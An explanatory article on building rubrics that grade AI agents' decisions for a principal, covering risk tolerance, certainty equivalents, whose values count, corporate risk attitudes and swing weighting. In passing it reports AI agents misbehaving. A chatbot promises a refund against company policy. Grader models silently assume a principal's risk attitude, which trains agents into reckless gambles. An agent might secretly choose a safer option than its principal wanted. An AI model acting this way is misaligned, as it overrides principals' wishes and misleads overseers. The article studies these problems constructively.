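# Writing a principal's values and risk attitude into rubrics that grade AI agents' decisions

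## Why a decision cannot be graded without knowing what the principal wants

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that makes choices and takes actions without step-by-step direction from a person. Many agents decide on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. They choose a supplier, accept or refuse an offer, or move savings from one fund to another. To test how well an agent decides, or to train it to decide better, companies and researchers often score its decisions against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. The rubric author writes the criteria and sets their weights, and the grader applies them. Either can be a person or a model.

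A decision is harder to grade than a sum because two principals can face the same options at the same odds and rightly choose differently. For example, a principal who needs the money next month and cannot afford a loss might refuse a gamble that one with plenty in reserve would gladly take. The established approach in decision analysis, a discipline that grew out of operations research and systems analysis after the Second World War, is to treat what the decision-maker wants, including how much risk they accept, as an input that somebody has to write down before anyone can call the choice good or bad.

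### From rubric to reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a rubric as a structured instrument with criteria for several dimensions and levels of quality. The usual way to get a number out of one is a weighted sum. The grader scores the response on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results:

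score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

An evaluator can use that number to compare agents. A developer can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many responses and shifts towards the ones that score higher.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole procedure. The researchers took about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, and had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each from a reference answer. The model labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model then judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. The model in training wrote sixteen answers to each question and learned from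 their rewards. In a variant that scored better, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. That variant beat training on ratings without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

A decision made on someone's behalf may have no reference answer until the principal's wishes are known, so a decision rubric needs a values criterion, under which the grader checks whether the choice serves what the principal wants. Rubrics in use already include such criteria. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisors by Gong, Jiang and colleagues, a language model rates each advisor's personalization from 0 to 2, based on how well the advice adapts to the user's risk profile. The benchmark assigns every simulated investor a risk profile in advance, so the grader has something to check the advice against.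 Many rubric writers skip that step and write that the choice should "reflect the principal's values" without recording what those values are.

### Judging a decision by what was known when it was made

Decision analysts reject the idea that a grader can avoid asking what the principal wants by waiting to see how a decision turns out. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) gives several reasons. Results may arrive years later, they show only what followed from the chosen option, and grading by them rewards people who got lucky. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer) gives the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives without an accident, but whose decision to drive was still a bad one.

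McNamee and Celona instead call a decision good if it follows logically from the decision-maker's alternatives, information and values. An evaluator can apply that test before any result comes in, and can call a decision good even if their own values would have led them to pick another option. Under this test, a grader who would have chosen differently can't give a low mark for that reason unless they hold the principal's values.

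Business people often object that results are what count, and McNamee and Celona grant that this is largely true of routine operations, where little is uncertain and a careful process nearly always produces a good result. Their distinction between a good decision and a good result matters where chance plays a large part. They also answer the complaint that nobody can decide well on poor information. Waiting for better information takes time and money, so it is one of the options, and some uncertainties remain until the result is known.

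*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) raises a related problem with scoring AI systems' choices against an answer key built from expert judgments or realized outcomes. Keys built from outcomes mix luck into the score, and keys built from expert judgments are expensive and vary with the experts. A perfectly consistent agent can also lose marks because its beliefs and values differ from those behind the key. Helzner instead proposes measuring how consistently an agent's choices fit a stated standard of rational choice. This can identify incoherent agents, but it cannot settle whether an agent served its principal, since an agent can consistently act on the wrong preferences.

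Language models also tend to judge decisions by their results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools, one of which had worked 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, which could see the full success record, picked a tool for the next run. Across eleven models, sessions that had read the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% for sessions that had read an irrelevant note. Much of the effect came from tasks whose record did not state that failures were independent, where suspecting a fault is not clearly a mistake. Even so, the lesson gave the session no new evidence. Telling the lesson-writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand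 reduced the share of worse picks from 11.6% to 7.5%.

### The six requirements of a good decision

Practitioners have broken the definition of a good decision into six requirements, which together go by the name of decision quality. In the wording of Spetzler and colleagues they are:

- an appropriate frame, meaning agreement on what problem the decision is meant to solve, what it covers and what it takes as given;
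- creative alternatives, since the choice can be no better than the best option on the list;
- relevant and reliable information, including honest probabilities for what nobody yet knows;
- clear values and tradeoffs, meaning what the decision-maker wants and how much of one thing they would give up for another;
- sound reasoning, which combines the options, the information and the values into a choice;
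- commitment to action, because a choice that nobody carries out produces nothing.

Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) is a one-page consulting tool for rating six requirements of a decision from 0 to 100% before making it. A rating of 100% means further improvement is not worthwhile. The lowest rating sets the quality of the whole decision, so an agent that frames the problem well, finds five good options and estimates every probability carefully has still made a poor decision if it had no idea what its principal wanted. In a weighted sum, high marks on the other requirements could make up for a zero on this one.

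Missing values affect more than their own score on the scale. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer write in *Decision Quality* (2016) that alternatives cannot be compared effectively until someone has said what they want. Sound reasoning therefore depends on clear values too, since it has to end in a ranking. McNamee and Celona list two tradeoffs that arise in almost every decision: results now against results later, and expected return against risk. Rubric authors most easily overlook the risk tradeoff, which decision analysts can write down exactly.

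### Utility functions, certainty equivalents and risk tolerance

A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by their average payoff alone. Few people are risk-neutral when the stakes are large for them. McNamee and Celona describe seminars in which senior executives bid for the right to toss a coin for $200 or nothing. The average payoff is $100, but most bids fell between $40 and $60.

The highest price at which such a bidder would still take the toss is roughly its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the principal finds exactly as good as the gamble. (McNamee and Celona write "certain equivalent".) Someone who finds a sure $60 exactly as good as the coin toss has a certainty equivalent of $60. That person gives up the remaining $40 of the toss's expected value to avoid the risk.

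Asking for a certainty equivalent every time would be slow, and people answer inconsistently. A utility function avoids these problems by giving each outcome a number, such that the preferred gamble has the higher average number. McNamee and Celona prove that anyone who accepts five rules of consistent preference has such a function. One rule is that someone who prefers a Mercedes to a Ford and a Ford to a Volkswagen also prefers the Mercedes to the Volkswagen. For a cautious person, the function flattens as payoffs rise and steepens as losses grow, so an extra $20 matters less on top of $200 than on top of nothing.

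Over a reasonable range of money, an exponential function fits most people and companies well. Its simplest form is u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R), where x is the payoff and R is the risk tolerance, a sum of money that sets how cautious the function is. A larger R means less caution, and as R grows without limit the person becomes risk-neutral. Analysts usually find R by asking the principal about simple gambles. With R in hand, the certainty equivalent of any gamble follows in three steps: turn each payoff x into its utility, average the utilities using the probabilities p, and convert that average back into money. Written as one formula, this is

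CE = −R ln( Σ p · exp(−x/R) )

where the sum runs over all the possible payoffs. The exponential form has a convenient property for graders. If every payoff rises by $50, the certainty equivalent rises by exactly $50, so the grader does not need to know how much money the principal already has. The price of that convenience is some realism, since many people would accept more risk if they were richer.

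### One choice under three risk tolerances

Suppose an agent must choose one of three contracts for its principal. All sums are in thousands of dollars. Option A pays 200 for certain. Option B has a 50% chance of paying 900 and a 50% chance of losing 200, for an average of 350. Option C has an 80% chance of paying 300 and a 20% chance of paying 50, for an average of 250. The options, payoffs and probabilities are known and undisputed.

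For a cautious principal with R = 100, the exponential function gives the payoff of 900 a utility of almost exactly 1 and the loss of 200 a utility of about −6.39. These average to roughly −2.69, which converts to a certainty equivalent of −131, so this principal would pay up to 131 to avoid option B. Option C has a certainty equivalent of 183, slightly less than the sure 200 of option A. The rest of the table shows the same calculation for two bolder principals.

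| Option | Payoffs | Average | CE at R = 100 | CE at R = 500 | CE at R = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 for sure | 200 | **200** | 200 | 200 |
| B | 50%: 900; 50%: −200 | 350 | −131 | 94 | **275** |
| C | 80%: 300; 20%: 50 | 250 | 183 | **239** | 247 |

Each option is best for one of the three principals. Option A is best when R is below about 131, C when R is between about 131 and 1,425, and B when R is higher.

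McNamee and Celona advise using the exponential function only where no payoff is much larger than R, and the 900 here is nine times the R of 100. They add that when so much is at stake, decision-makers should look at the spread of outcomes and not rely on the function alone. The −131 is therefore better read as a strong dislike of option B than as a price.

A grader needs some information about R, but not always an exact value. In the book's running example, a company called Positronics weighs bids of $300,000, $500,000 and $700,000 for a contract. The $500,000 bid is best until risk tolerance falls to around $120,000, when the $700,000 bid becomes best because it carries no chance of a loss. The company's president had an R of about $1 million, so no plausible error in measuring it would have changed the answer. McNamee and Celona report that this happens often. Similarly, a grader could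 assess the choice among the three contracts knowing only that R is between 200 and 1,000, since C is best throughout that range.

A grader who has not been told R cannot tell from the agent's reasoning or the facts of the case whether a choice passes the item "the choice reflects the principal's values". If the agent chose B and explained the odds correctly, the item passes at R = 2,000. It fails at R = 500, where B is worth 145 less to the principal than C (94 against 239), and at R = 100, where B is worth 331 less than A. Choosing A would pass only at R = 100. Choosing C would pass only at R = 500, although C is worth just 17 less than the best option at R = 100 and 28 less at R = 2,000.

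McNamee and Celona would rarely show executives a utility function, because they say the spread of possible profits is usually enough. This works because the people whose money is at stake can look at the spread and react to it. The grader scoring an agent's decisions is usually someone else, often a language model, so it needs a written description of the principal's attitude to risk.

When R is missing, a model may well supply one without saying so. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about stated preferences. The models were far less accurate on questions with no determinate answer than on matched questions that had one. When the stated ranking of single items did not settle which of two bundles was preferred, all four models almost always favoured the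 bundle with the best single item, even against a bundle of twenty items, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. This is indirect evidence about a missing R, because the study concerned rankings and not gambles, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The situations are similar, though, in that neither question has an answer until someone adds a premise.

In training, the agent learns to act on the added premise. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to framing, probabilities, reasoning and the principal's values. An agent that meets the first three criteria earns 1.0 if the grader passes its choice on values and 0.75 if not. A grader that tacitly assumes a bold principal will repeatedly give option B the full reward, and the agent will learn to pick similar gambles, including for principals with an R of 100.

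A grader without R can still respond correctly by marking the item as impossible to judge. Hosseini and colleagues found that models reported missing information more often when the prompt offered "there is not enough information to decide" as an explicit choice. In one of their tests, adding this choice helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick it even when the stated preferences settled the question.

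## Deciding whose values and risk attitude the rubric should carry

Before writing a values criterion, a rubric author has to decide whose values it refers to. The obvious candidate is the person instructing the agent, but others include the developer, who decides how every copy of the agent behaves; any organisation running the agent for its own purposes; and people who never agreed to use the agent but may bear losses from its decisions. These parties can have different attitudes to risk, and a different attitude was enough to change the right answer in the choice among the three contracts.

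### Four candidates

One reason to use the user's values and risk attitude is that the user usually lives with the result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for Rethink Priorities, gives the example of Nate and Kate, who like the same restaurant best and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to a duller place that is certain to have room. An assistant that sent Kate to the better restaurant for her own good would override her plans without her consent.

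The case for giving developers a say in the rubric is that they may have to answer for an agent's actions, in court or in public, and so have a reason to limit the risks the agent takes. In 2016, for example, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus while its passenger was neither asked nor able to supervise it, and Google accepted some of the blame. Developers also owe their users a duty of care. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an investment agent that put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, even to a client who wanted one.

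Sometimes an agent talks to a user while acting for a different principal. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that company policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay it. The airline was the principal, but a grader who mistakenly applied the customer's preferences would give that promise full marks.

An agent's decisions may endanger people who are neither users nor principals. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late and whose self-driving car therefore goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. The passenger's attitude can settle how much risk of lateness to accept, but the other people on the road never agreed to the danger. Researchers in a Stockholm University project argue that the strength of a person's right against being put at risk depends on that person's own attitude to risk. Nobody can survey every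 pedestrian about their attitude to risk, so a practical rubric would probably contain a fixed limit on the harm an agent may risk to outsiders.

A rubric can combine several of these claims. It might use the user's attitude for the user's own money, a range set by the developer, and a limit on harm to others. But it still needs one party's R to rank the contracts.

### An agent that copies its user or a tool with a fixed setting

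Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an agent relates to its user. A proxy agent represents the user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as a good personal assistant would. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer fixes and discloses, and users choose whether to use it, as employees choose among the funds in a retirement plan.

The choice between a fixed tool and one that copies the user depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than safe investments would have. If caution is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing, and this view suits the fixed tool. If the client also minds having their savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit, and this view favours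 copying the user. The bet also fails McNamee and Celona's test of a good decision, because it did not follow from the client's preferences when the adviser made it.

Another reason to copy the user's risk attitude is that an agent sending emails and arranging meetings in their name misrepresents them if it is much bolder or more cautious than they are. Users can also predict what a faithful copy will do by asking what they would do themselves, and they can more easily accept responsibility for its actions.

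The argument for the fixed tool is that people's caution about single choices can work against their long-term aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, against 14% for the other, so the figures don't show that everyone should have chosen it, but they let an investor see the tradeoff before choosing. Likewise, the developer of a travel assistant with a fixed setting could publish how many flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports. A developer can't easily publish such a record for an agent that behaves differently for each user. Copying each user's attitude also requires measuring it, and risk questionnaires are not very reliable.

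*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) lists three positions on choosing for someone else. The chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the other person's. An AI agent that copies its principal's risk attitude follows the third position, and a tool with a fixed attitude is compatible with either of the first two.

Many designs fall between the two models. A developer can copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, or use the typical attitude of the user's demographic group. It can also offer a menu of fixed settings, or use one setting for all users that varies with the stakes and the subject.

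A grader needs the individual user's R to judge a copying agent and the published R to judge a fixed tool. Whether the tool suited the user is a separate question. A tool advertised with an R of 2,000 that picks option B has behaved as its developer said it would, even if it didn't suit the customer who bought it.

### Option B for one user and for a hundred

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whom an artificial agent acts for, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent could act for its individual user, or for a developer or regulator who controls the choices of many such agents. Thoma shows that when risk is involved, the user and the developer or regulator can reasonably want different choices from the same agent.

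Option B shows the conflict. Its even chance of gaining 900 or losing 200, in thousands of dollars, was a bad gamble for a single user with an R of 100 or 500. Suppose a developer sets the policy for 100 users who each face this choice, with independent results. If every agent takes B, the total gain averages 35,000 with a standard deviation of 5,500. If every agent takes the sure 200 of option A, the total is 20,000. B does worse than A only if 36 or fewer of the 100 gambles succeed, which has a probability of about 0.3%. Option C's total averages 25,000 and beats B's only about 4% of the time.

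This happens because the average grows a hundredfold while the standard deviation, which is 550 for one user, grows only tenfold. Thoma makes the same argument with a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many thoughtful people would save the one, which Thoma considers neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 independent cases, taking the gamble every time saves 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. In that case, Thoma considers it unreasonably cautious to refuse the gamble.

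However, no single user receives the total. Around 50 of the 100 users lose 200 each, and the others do not compensate them. The developer's policy leaves each user with the same odds as before, so a cautious user has no reason to agree to it. If the users split the total equally, even a user with an R of 100 would value their share at about 335, well above the sure 200. The developer's argument is therefore strongest where one party collects the pooled result, as a company does with many small contracts. It also requires independent results, because if all 100 contracts depended on the same event, there would be an even chance of losing 20,000 in total.

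If the agent acts for the user, the rubric uses the user's R, and an agent that takes B for a cautious user fails the values criterion. If all 100 users were cautious enough to prefer A, together they would give up 15,000 on average. Thoma points out that designers would have to ignore this effect of their own decision. She defends the user's perspective on the grounds that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that a company or state should not impose one view where individuals could decide for themselves.

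If the agent acts for the developer, the rubric should be risk-neutral and reward option B for everyone. This almost certainly raises the total, and it reflects that the developer is deciding for many people at once. But agents will make choices that their users would reject even after careful thought, and companies will control decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma thinks it is unfair to hold users responsible for choices they would reject, and equally unfair to hold developers responsible for the poor totals that result from users' caution.

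Someone has to choose between the user's and the developer's perspectives before designing the agent, because the two frame the decision differently. According to Thoma, the standard approach to building AI agents takes the developer's perspective by default, since it maximises the expected value of a stated objective and so is risk-neutral about it. The conflict is smaller when one user faces the same modest gamble many times, because that user collects the pooled result and so has their own reason to be nearly risk-neutral.

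### When nobody knows the principal's attitude

A rubric author who decides to follow the user may find that nobody has asked the user about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes a person's values with a utility for each outcome and their attitude to risk with a risk function, r(p), which gives the weight of a benefit that arrives with probability p. For someone who values every extra dollar equally, option B is worth −200 + r(0.5) × 1,100. If r(p) = p, this is B's average of 350. A cautious person with r(p) = p² values B at only 75 and C at 210.

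Many risk functions are consistent, but Buchak considers a slightly narrower range reasonable. Someone who never drives anywhere for fear of an accident is consistent, but gives the worst case too much weight.

This distinction matters for the default rule that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote from her work. Under that rule, someone choosing for a person whose attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude within reason, and should switch to the person's own attitude once it is known. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but could repair the belts and arrive late without permission, even if every passenger would have preferred to take the risk. Thoma mentions the same rule as attractive for designers who act on users' behalf without knowing their attitudes.

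Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts losses but not missed gains. A client whose planner was too cautious can reasonably complain of missing a chance at something they value. Treating that complaint as less serious than one about a loss is already risk-averse, so the rule assumes part of what it is meant to support. They also note that Buchak presents the asymmetry as part of ordinary morality without justifying it further.

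The three contracts partly answer her. Wrongly choosing A costs the boldest of the three principals 75, and wrongly choosing B costs the most cautious one 331. Recklessness is therefore a much worse mistake than excessive caution in this case, and the stated sums are enough to establish this without appealing to common morality. But choosing C would cost none of the three more than 28, so the figures favour a moderately cautious default over the most cautious one.

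Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even when it does not have the highest expected utility. Hecht finds this easier to justify when all the options are bad. An example might be a principal who will go out of business without 500 by next month, when only option B could pay that much. Buchak's rule can allow for some of these cases, since a risk attitude that guarantees ruin hardly seems reasonable.

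Other critics object to Buchak's extension of the idea from one person to a whole society. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her method can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that its assumptions are untenable. These criticisms mostly don't affect the rule for a single unknown principal, but they are a reason for care before applying the attitude of the most cautious reasonable user to everyone, which Buchak also recommends for groups. Buchak (2026) has since outlined a more general framework that covers both known and unknown attitudes.

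A rubric that adopts the default should also state the limit of reasonable caution, because otherwise each grader will set their own. The default choice is option A if an R of 100 is reasonable, but option C if the lowest reasonable R is 200.

### How much risk a company should accept

When the principal is a company, it is less clear whose attitude counts. Decision analysts have usually interviewed senior executives and estimated a single R for the whole firm. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) reports two rules of thumb from this work. The decision analyst Ronald Howard typically found an R near one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity, the owners' stake as recorded in its accounts. McNamee and Celona suggest about 20% of the firm's market value, a ratio that transfers better between industries.

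Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, found that Howard based his rule on three oil and chemical companies he assessed in the mid-1970s. Their shares then traded below book value, so both rules gave similar answers. By 2005 the answers were very different. For ExxonMobil, Howard's rule implied an R of $18.5 billion, and McNamee and Celona's market-value rule implied $70.4 billion. The difference can also change a small company's decision. A firm with a book value of 3,000 and a market value of 9,000, again in thousands of dollars, would have an R of 500 under Howard's rule and should choose option C. Under the market-value rule, its R would be 1,800 and it should choose B.

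Smith questions whether executives' attitudes should count at all, since managers have a legal duty to act in shareholders' interests. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a firm receives only that fraction of any gain or loss, so a shareholder with risk tolerance R would want the firm to act with a risk tolerance of R/s. Someone with an R of $100,000 and $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company owns one millionth of it, and would want the company to have a risk tolerance of $100 billion.

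Smith also expresses the firm's R as a multiple of its value. If p is a shareholder's risk tolerance as a fraction of their wealth, and f is the fraction of their wealth invested in the firm, they want the firm's R to be p/f times its value. A shareholder with p = 1/6 and f = 1/60 wants an R of ten times the firm's value. The same person would want Howard's one-sixth only if they had all their wealth in the firm, as some managers nearly do. Smith concludes that a firm whose shareholders have at most about 5% of their wealth in it should have an R at least equal to its value. For risks independent of the wider economy, the firm would then be nearly risk-neutral about all but the largest.

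This does not apply to a business whose owner has little other wealth. If the owner of the firm worth 9,000 had all their wealth in it and p = 1/10, they would want an R of 900, which makes option C the best contract. A risk-neutral rubric suited to a large listed company would wrongly reward option B.

Bickel asked whether a firm owned by risk-neutral shareholders could still have good reasons for caution. He modelled three possible reasons and calculated the R each would justify. The cost of financial distress, such as lost customers and legal fees, justified an R of 5.6 times the firm's value in his main example, and at least four times across the range he considered. The cost of raising outside money also justified an R above the rules of thumb, even under extreme assumptions.

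Managers' incentives explained more of the caution. Shareholders want managers to have a stake in the results, but managers who dislike risk need higher pay to bear it, so uncertainty costs the shareholders money. In this model, the firm's R equals the manager's risk tolerance divided by the manager's share of the result. For some companies, R came to 4% to 20% of the market value of equity, which gives McNamee and Celona's rule some support. For others, it was around five times the market value of equity.

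Bickel treats a corporate utility function as a shortcut for costs that the analysis leaves out. A rubric author should therefore check which costs the payoffs already include. If the 200 loss in option B already includes the damage to the firm's credit, lowering R because of that damage counts it twice.

### Willingness to take risk and capacity to bear it

Smith's ratio p/f combines two things that a rubric should keep separate: the shareholder's willingness to take risk (p), which only they can state, and the fraction of their wealth in the firm (f), which anyone with their accounts can check. With a p of 1/6, a shareholder with 1% of their wealth in the firm would want an R of about 17 times the firm's value, while one with all their wealth in it would want an R of about 0.17 times that value.

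A principal may also be willing to take a risk that they can't afford. Suppose someone with an R of 2,000 has only 150 in reserve and no way to borrow. Option B has the highest certainty equivalent for them, but half the time they would be unable to pay the full loss. The exponential utility function does not account for the principal's wealth, so the certainty equivalent does not reflect this problem. The rubric needs a separate hard limit that no gain elsewhere can override, such as "never accept a possible loss larger than the available reserve".

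The opposite mistake is to treat a principal's capacity to take risks as willingness to take them. A principal with 10,000 in reserve could survive losing 200 and may still prefer the sure 200 of option A. A grader who takes off marks for choosing A because this principal "could afford to be bolder" is replacing the principal's risk attitude with their own.

A principal's stated wishes can also conflict with their circumstances. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. Similarly, a rubric could credit an AI agent for declining the transaction and explaining why, but not for secretly choosing something safer.

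### What to record

The rubric should name the person or group whose attitude it carries, and keep that attitude separate from the facts about capacity. For an owner-managed company choosing among the three contracts, an entry might read:

> This rubric uses the owner's risk attitude, R = 500, for contracts with payoffs between −200 and 900. The available reserve is 400, and no contract may risk a larger loss. The owner approved this entry on 1 March. It lapses on 1 September, or earlier if the reserve falls below 400 or the company changes hands.

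If the developer set the risk attitude, or the author used a default, the entry should record that. A reader can then tell whether a low score means the agent misjudged the owner's wishes or the owner disagreed with the developer.

The name of the approver matters because advisers and authors can substitute their own attitude for the client's. Approval also has to be informed. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by asking users to approve an agent's plans at the last second. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its supervising driver believed that an automatic braking system was on, although Uber had disabled it, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. An owner who signs off "R = 500" without an explanation has not given informed approval either. It would be better to show them that, at this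 setting, the agent will turn down option B and prefer C to a sure 200.

An approval should lapse when the facts behind it change, and also on a fixed date, because attitudes can change without any visible event. The rubric's author can then ask again, use the stated default, or tell graders to mark the values criterion as impossible to judge. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether they still want decisions like that one. The answers could be useful, but an agent that asks only after losses may be asking when people are most cautious, so the rubric should keep the fixed date too.

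## Stating the principal's objectives and the exchange rates between them

The owner in the last section wanted only money, but most principals have several objectives. If a principal asks for a supplier who is "cheap, fast and safe", a grader can't tell whether the agent should have taken a cheap bid with late delivery or an expensive one with on-time delivery. The rubric author needs a list of the principal's objectives, a measure and a range for each, and the rates at which the principal would exchange one for another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines such a rate as the gain on one objective that makes up for a given loss on another.

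### Listing and measuring the objectives

Spetzler and colleagues observe that a principal needs to set out only what they want from the decision at hand, not their whole value system. Even this is hard to do from memory. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list the objectives they had in choosing their business school, then showed them 28 possible objectives. On average, the students marked 13.6 of these as relevant, including 7.6 that they had not listed themselves, and 71% had left out at least one of the five they went on to rank highest. A rubric author should therefore ask for the principal's own list first, then show a longer one. They should also note which list each objective came from, because an objective may look more relevant once someone sees it in print.

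The list then needs pruning. Including both "low price" and "good value for money" would count much of the same saving twice. The list should also leave out ways of reaching an objective. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) treats capacity as a training centre's objective and leaves out the number of trainers, because hiring more of them is only one way to increase capacity. "Obtains three quotes" is a way of getting a low price, and an agent that found the lowest price with one quote should not lose marks for getting only one.

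Each remaining objective needs a measure with a worst and a best level. "Cheap" can become the total price, which in this example runs from $200,000 to $300,000, and "fast" can become weeks of delay, from 0 to 4. "Safe" has no natural unit, so the author might describe several levels of safety in words and ask the principal to score them.

Equal steps on a measure are not always equally valuable. *Decision Analysis for Management Judgment* (Goodwin and Wright, 2004) describes a business owner choosing among seven offices of 400 to 1,500 square feet. The owner valued going from 400 to 700 square feet as much as going from 700 to 1,500, because the first change would relieve overcrowding. A curve through such points is called a value function. It assigns 0 to the worst level, 1 (or 100) to the best, and a number to each level between them that reflects how much the principal cares about reaching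 it. For the supplier, suppose that each dollar and each week matters as much as the last, so both value functions are straight lines.

### Adding the values together

The additive value function is the weighted sum that most rubrics already use, with a value function in place of each score:

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is the level an option reaches on an objective, v is the value of that level, and the weights w add up to 1. The function ranks outcomes that are certain, and finding out the principal's attitude to risk takes separate questions.

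The sum is valid only if the worth of an improvement on one objective does not depend on the levels of the others. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) calls this condition difference independence. Suppose some suppliers lend equipment free of charge until they deliver. A week's delay matters little to the principal with those suppliers and a lot with the others, so no single weight for delay is right. Principals usually reveal the problem by answering "it depends", and the Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to dismiss that answer.

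Redefining the measures often solves the problem. Here the author could replace delay and loan equipment with a single measure, "weeks without working equipment". Similarly, for an office whose smart image is worth little unless passers-by can see it, Goodwin and Wright suggest merging image and visibility into "ability to attract casual customers". If no merger works, the analyst can add a term that multiplies two values together, though this is less common.

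### Swing weighting step by step

A swing weight depends on how much the change from an objective's worst to its best level matters to the principal. For the supplier, the rubric author can find the weights in four steps:

1. Describe the worst possible bid, which costs $300,000 and arrives four weeks late.
2. Ask which objective the principal would move to its best level if they could move only one. This principal chooses price, since avoiding the full delay is worth $60,000 to them and the lowest price would save $100,000.
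3. Give that swing 100 points and ask how much the other one matters by comparison. The answer is 60.
4. Divide each number by the total of 160. Price gets a weight of 0.625 and delay gets 0.375.

Goodwin and Wright's owner went through the same steps with six objectives, from closeness to customers (100 points) down to car parking (10).

*Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), Raiffa and Keeney's manuscript of an influential textbook, describes an older method that reaches the same weights without asking for percentages. The analyst asks the principal what price would make a bid that is four weeks late exactly as good as a punctual one at $300,000. This principal says $240,000. That is 60% of the way from the worst price to the best, so the weight of delay must be 0.6 times the weight of price, which again gives 0.375 for delay and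 0.625 for price.

Weights found in either way hold only for the ranges in the question. If delays could reach eight weeks at the same $15,000 a week, avoiding the full delay would be worth $120,000. Adding the $100,000 price range would give a total of $220,000, so the weights would become 0.455 for price and 0.545 for delay, even though the principal's wishes had not changed. An author who kept the old weights would value a week of delay at only $7,500. A grader would then prefer a $200,000 bid that is four weeks late to a punctual $250,000 bid, although the punctual bid is worth $10,000 more to this principal.

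### Weighting by importance alone

Rubric authors more often ask how important each objective is, or give them all the same number of points without asking. Suppose a rubric gives up to 5 points for price and 5 for delay, over the original ranges. A punctual bid of $280,000 earns 1 point for price and 5 for delay, or 6 in total. A bid of $200,000 that is four weeks late earns 5 for price and 0 for delay, or 5 in total. The first bid wins, but the principal prefers the second by $20,000, because counting the four weeks as a cost of $60,000 brings that bid to only $260,000. The equal points aren't neutral, because they value a week of delay at $25,000.

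In Goodwin and Wright's more extreme example, office X has 400 square feet and is next to the customers, while office Y has 402 square feet and is 15 miles away. Someone who considers floor area five times as important as distance, and who scores the better office 100 and the worse one 0 on each measure, will choose Y to gain two square feet.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the labels "essential", "important" and "optional" into weights for their medical rubrics. These are also importance weights, but they probably do less harm there, because an answer either meets an item or doesn't, and the rubric author can see what the difference is. When the objective is price or delay, a label such as "important" doesn't specify how large a change it refers to.

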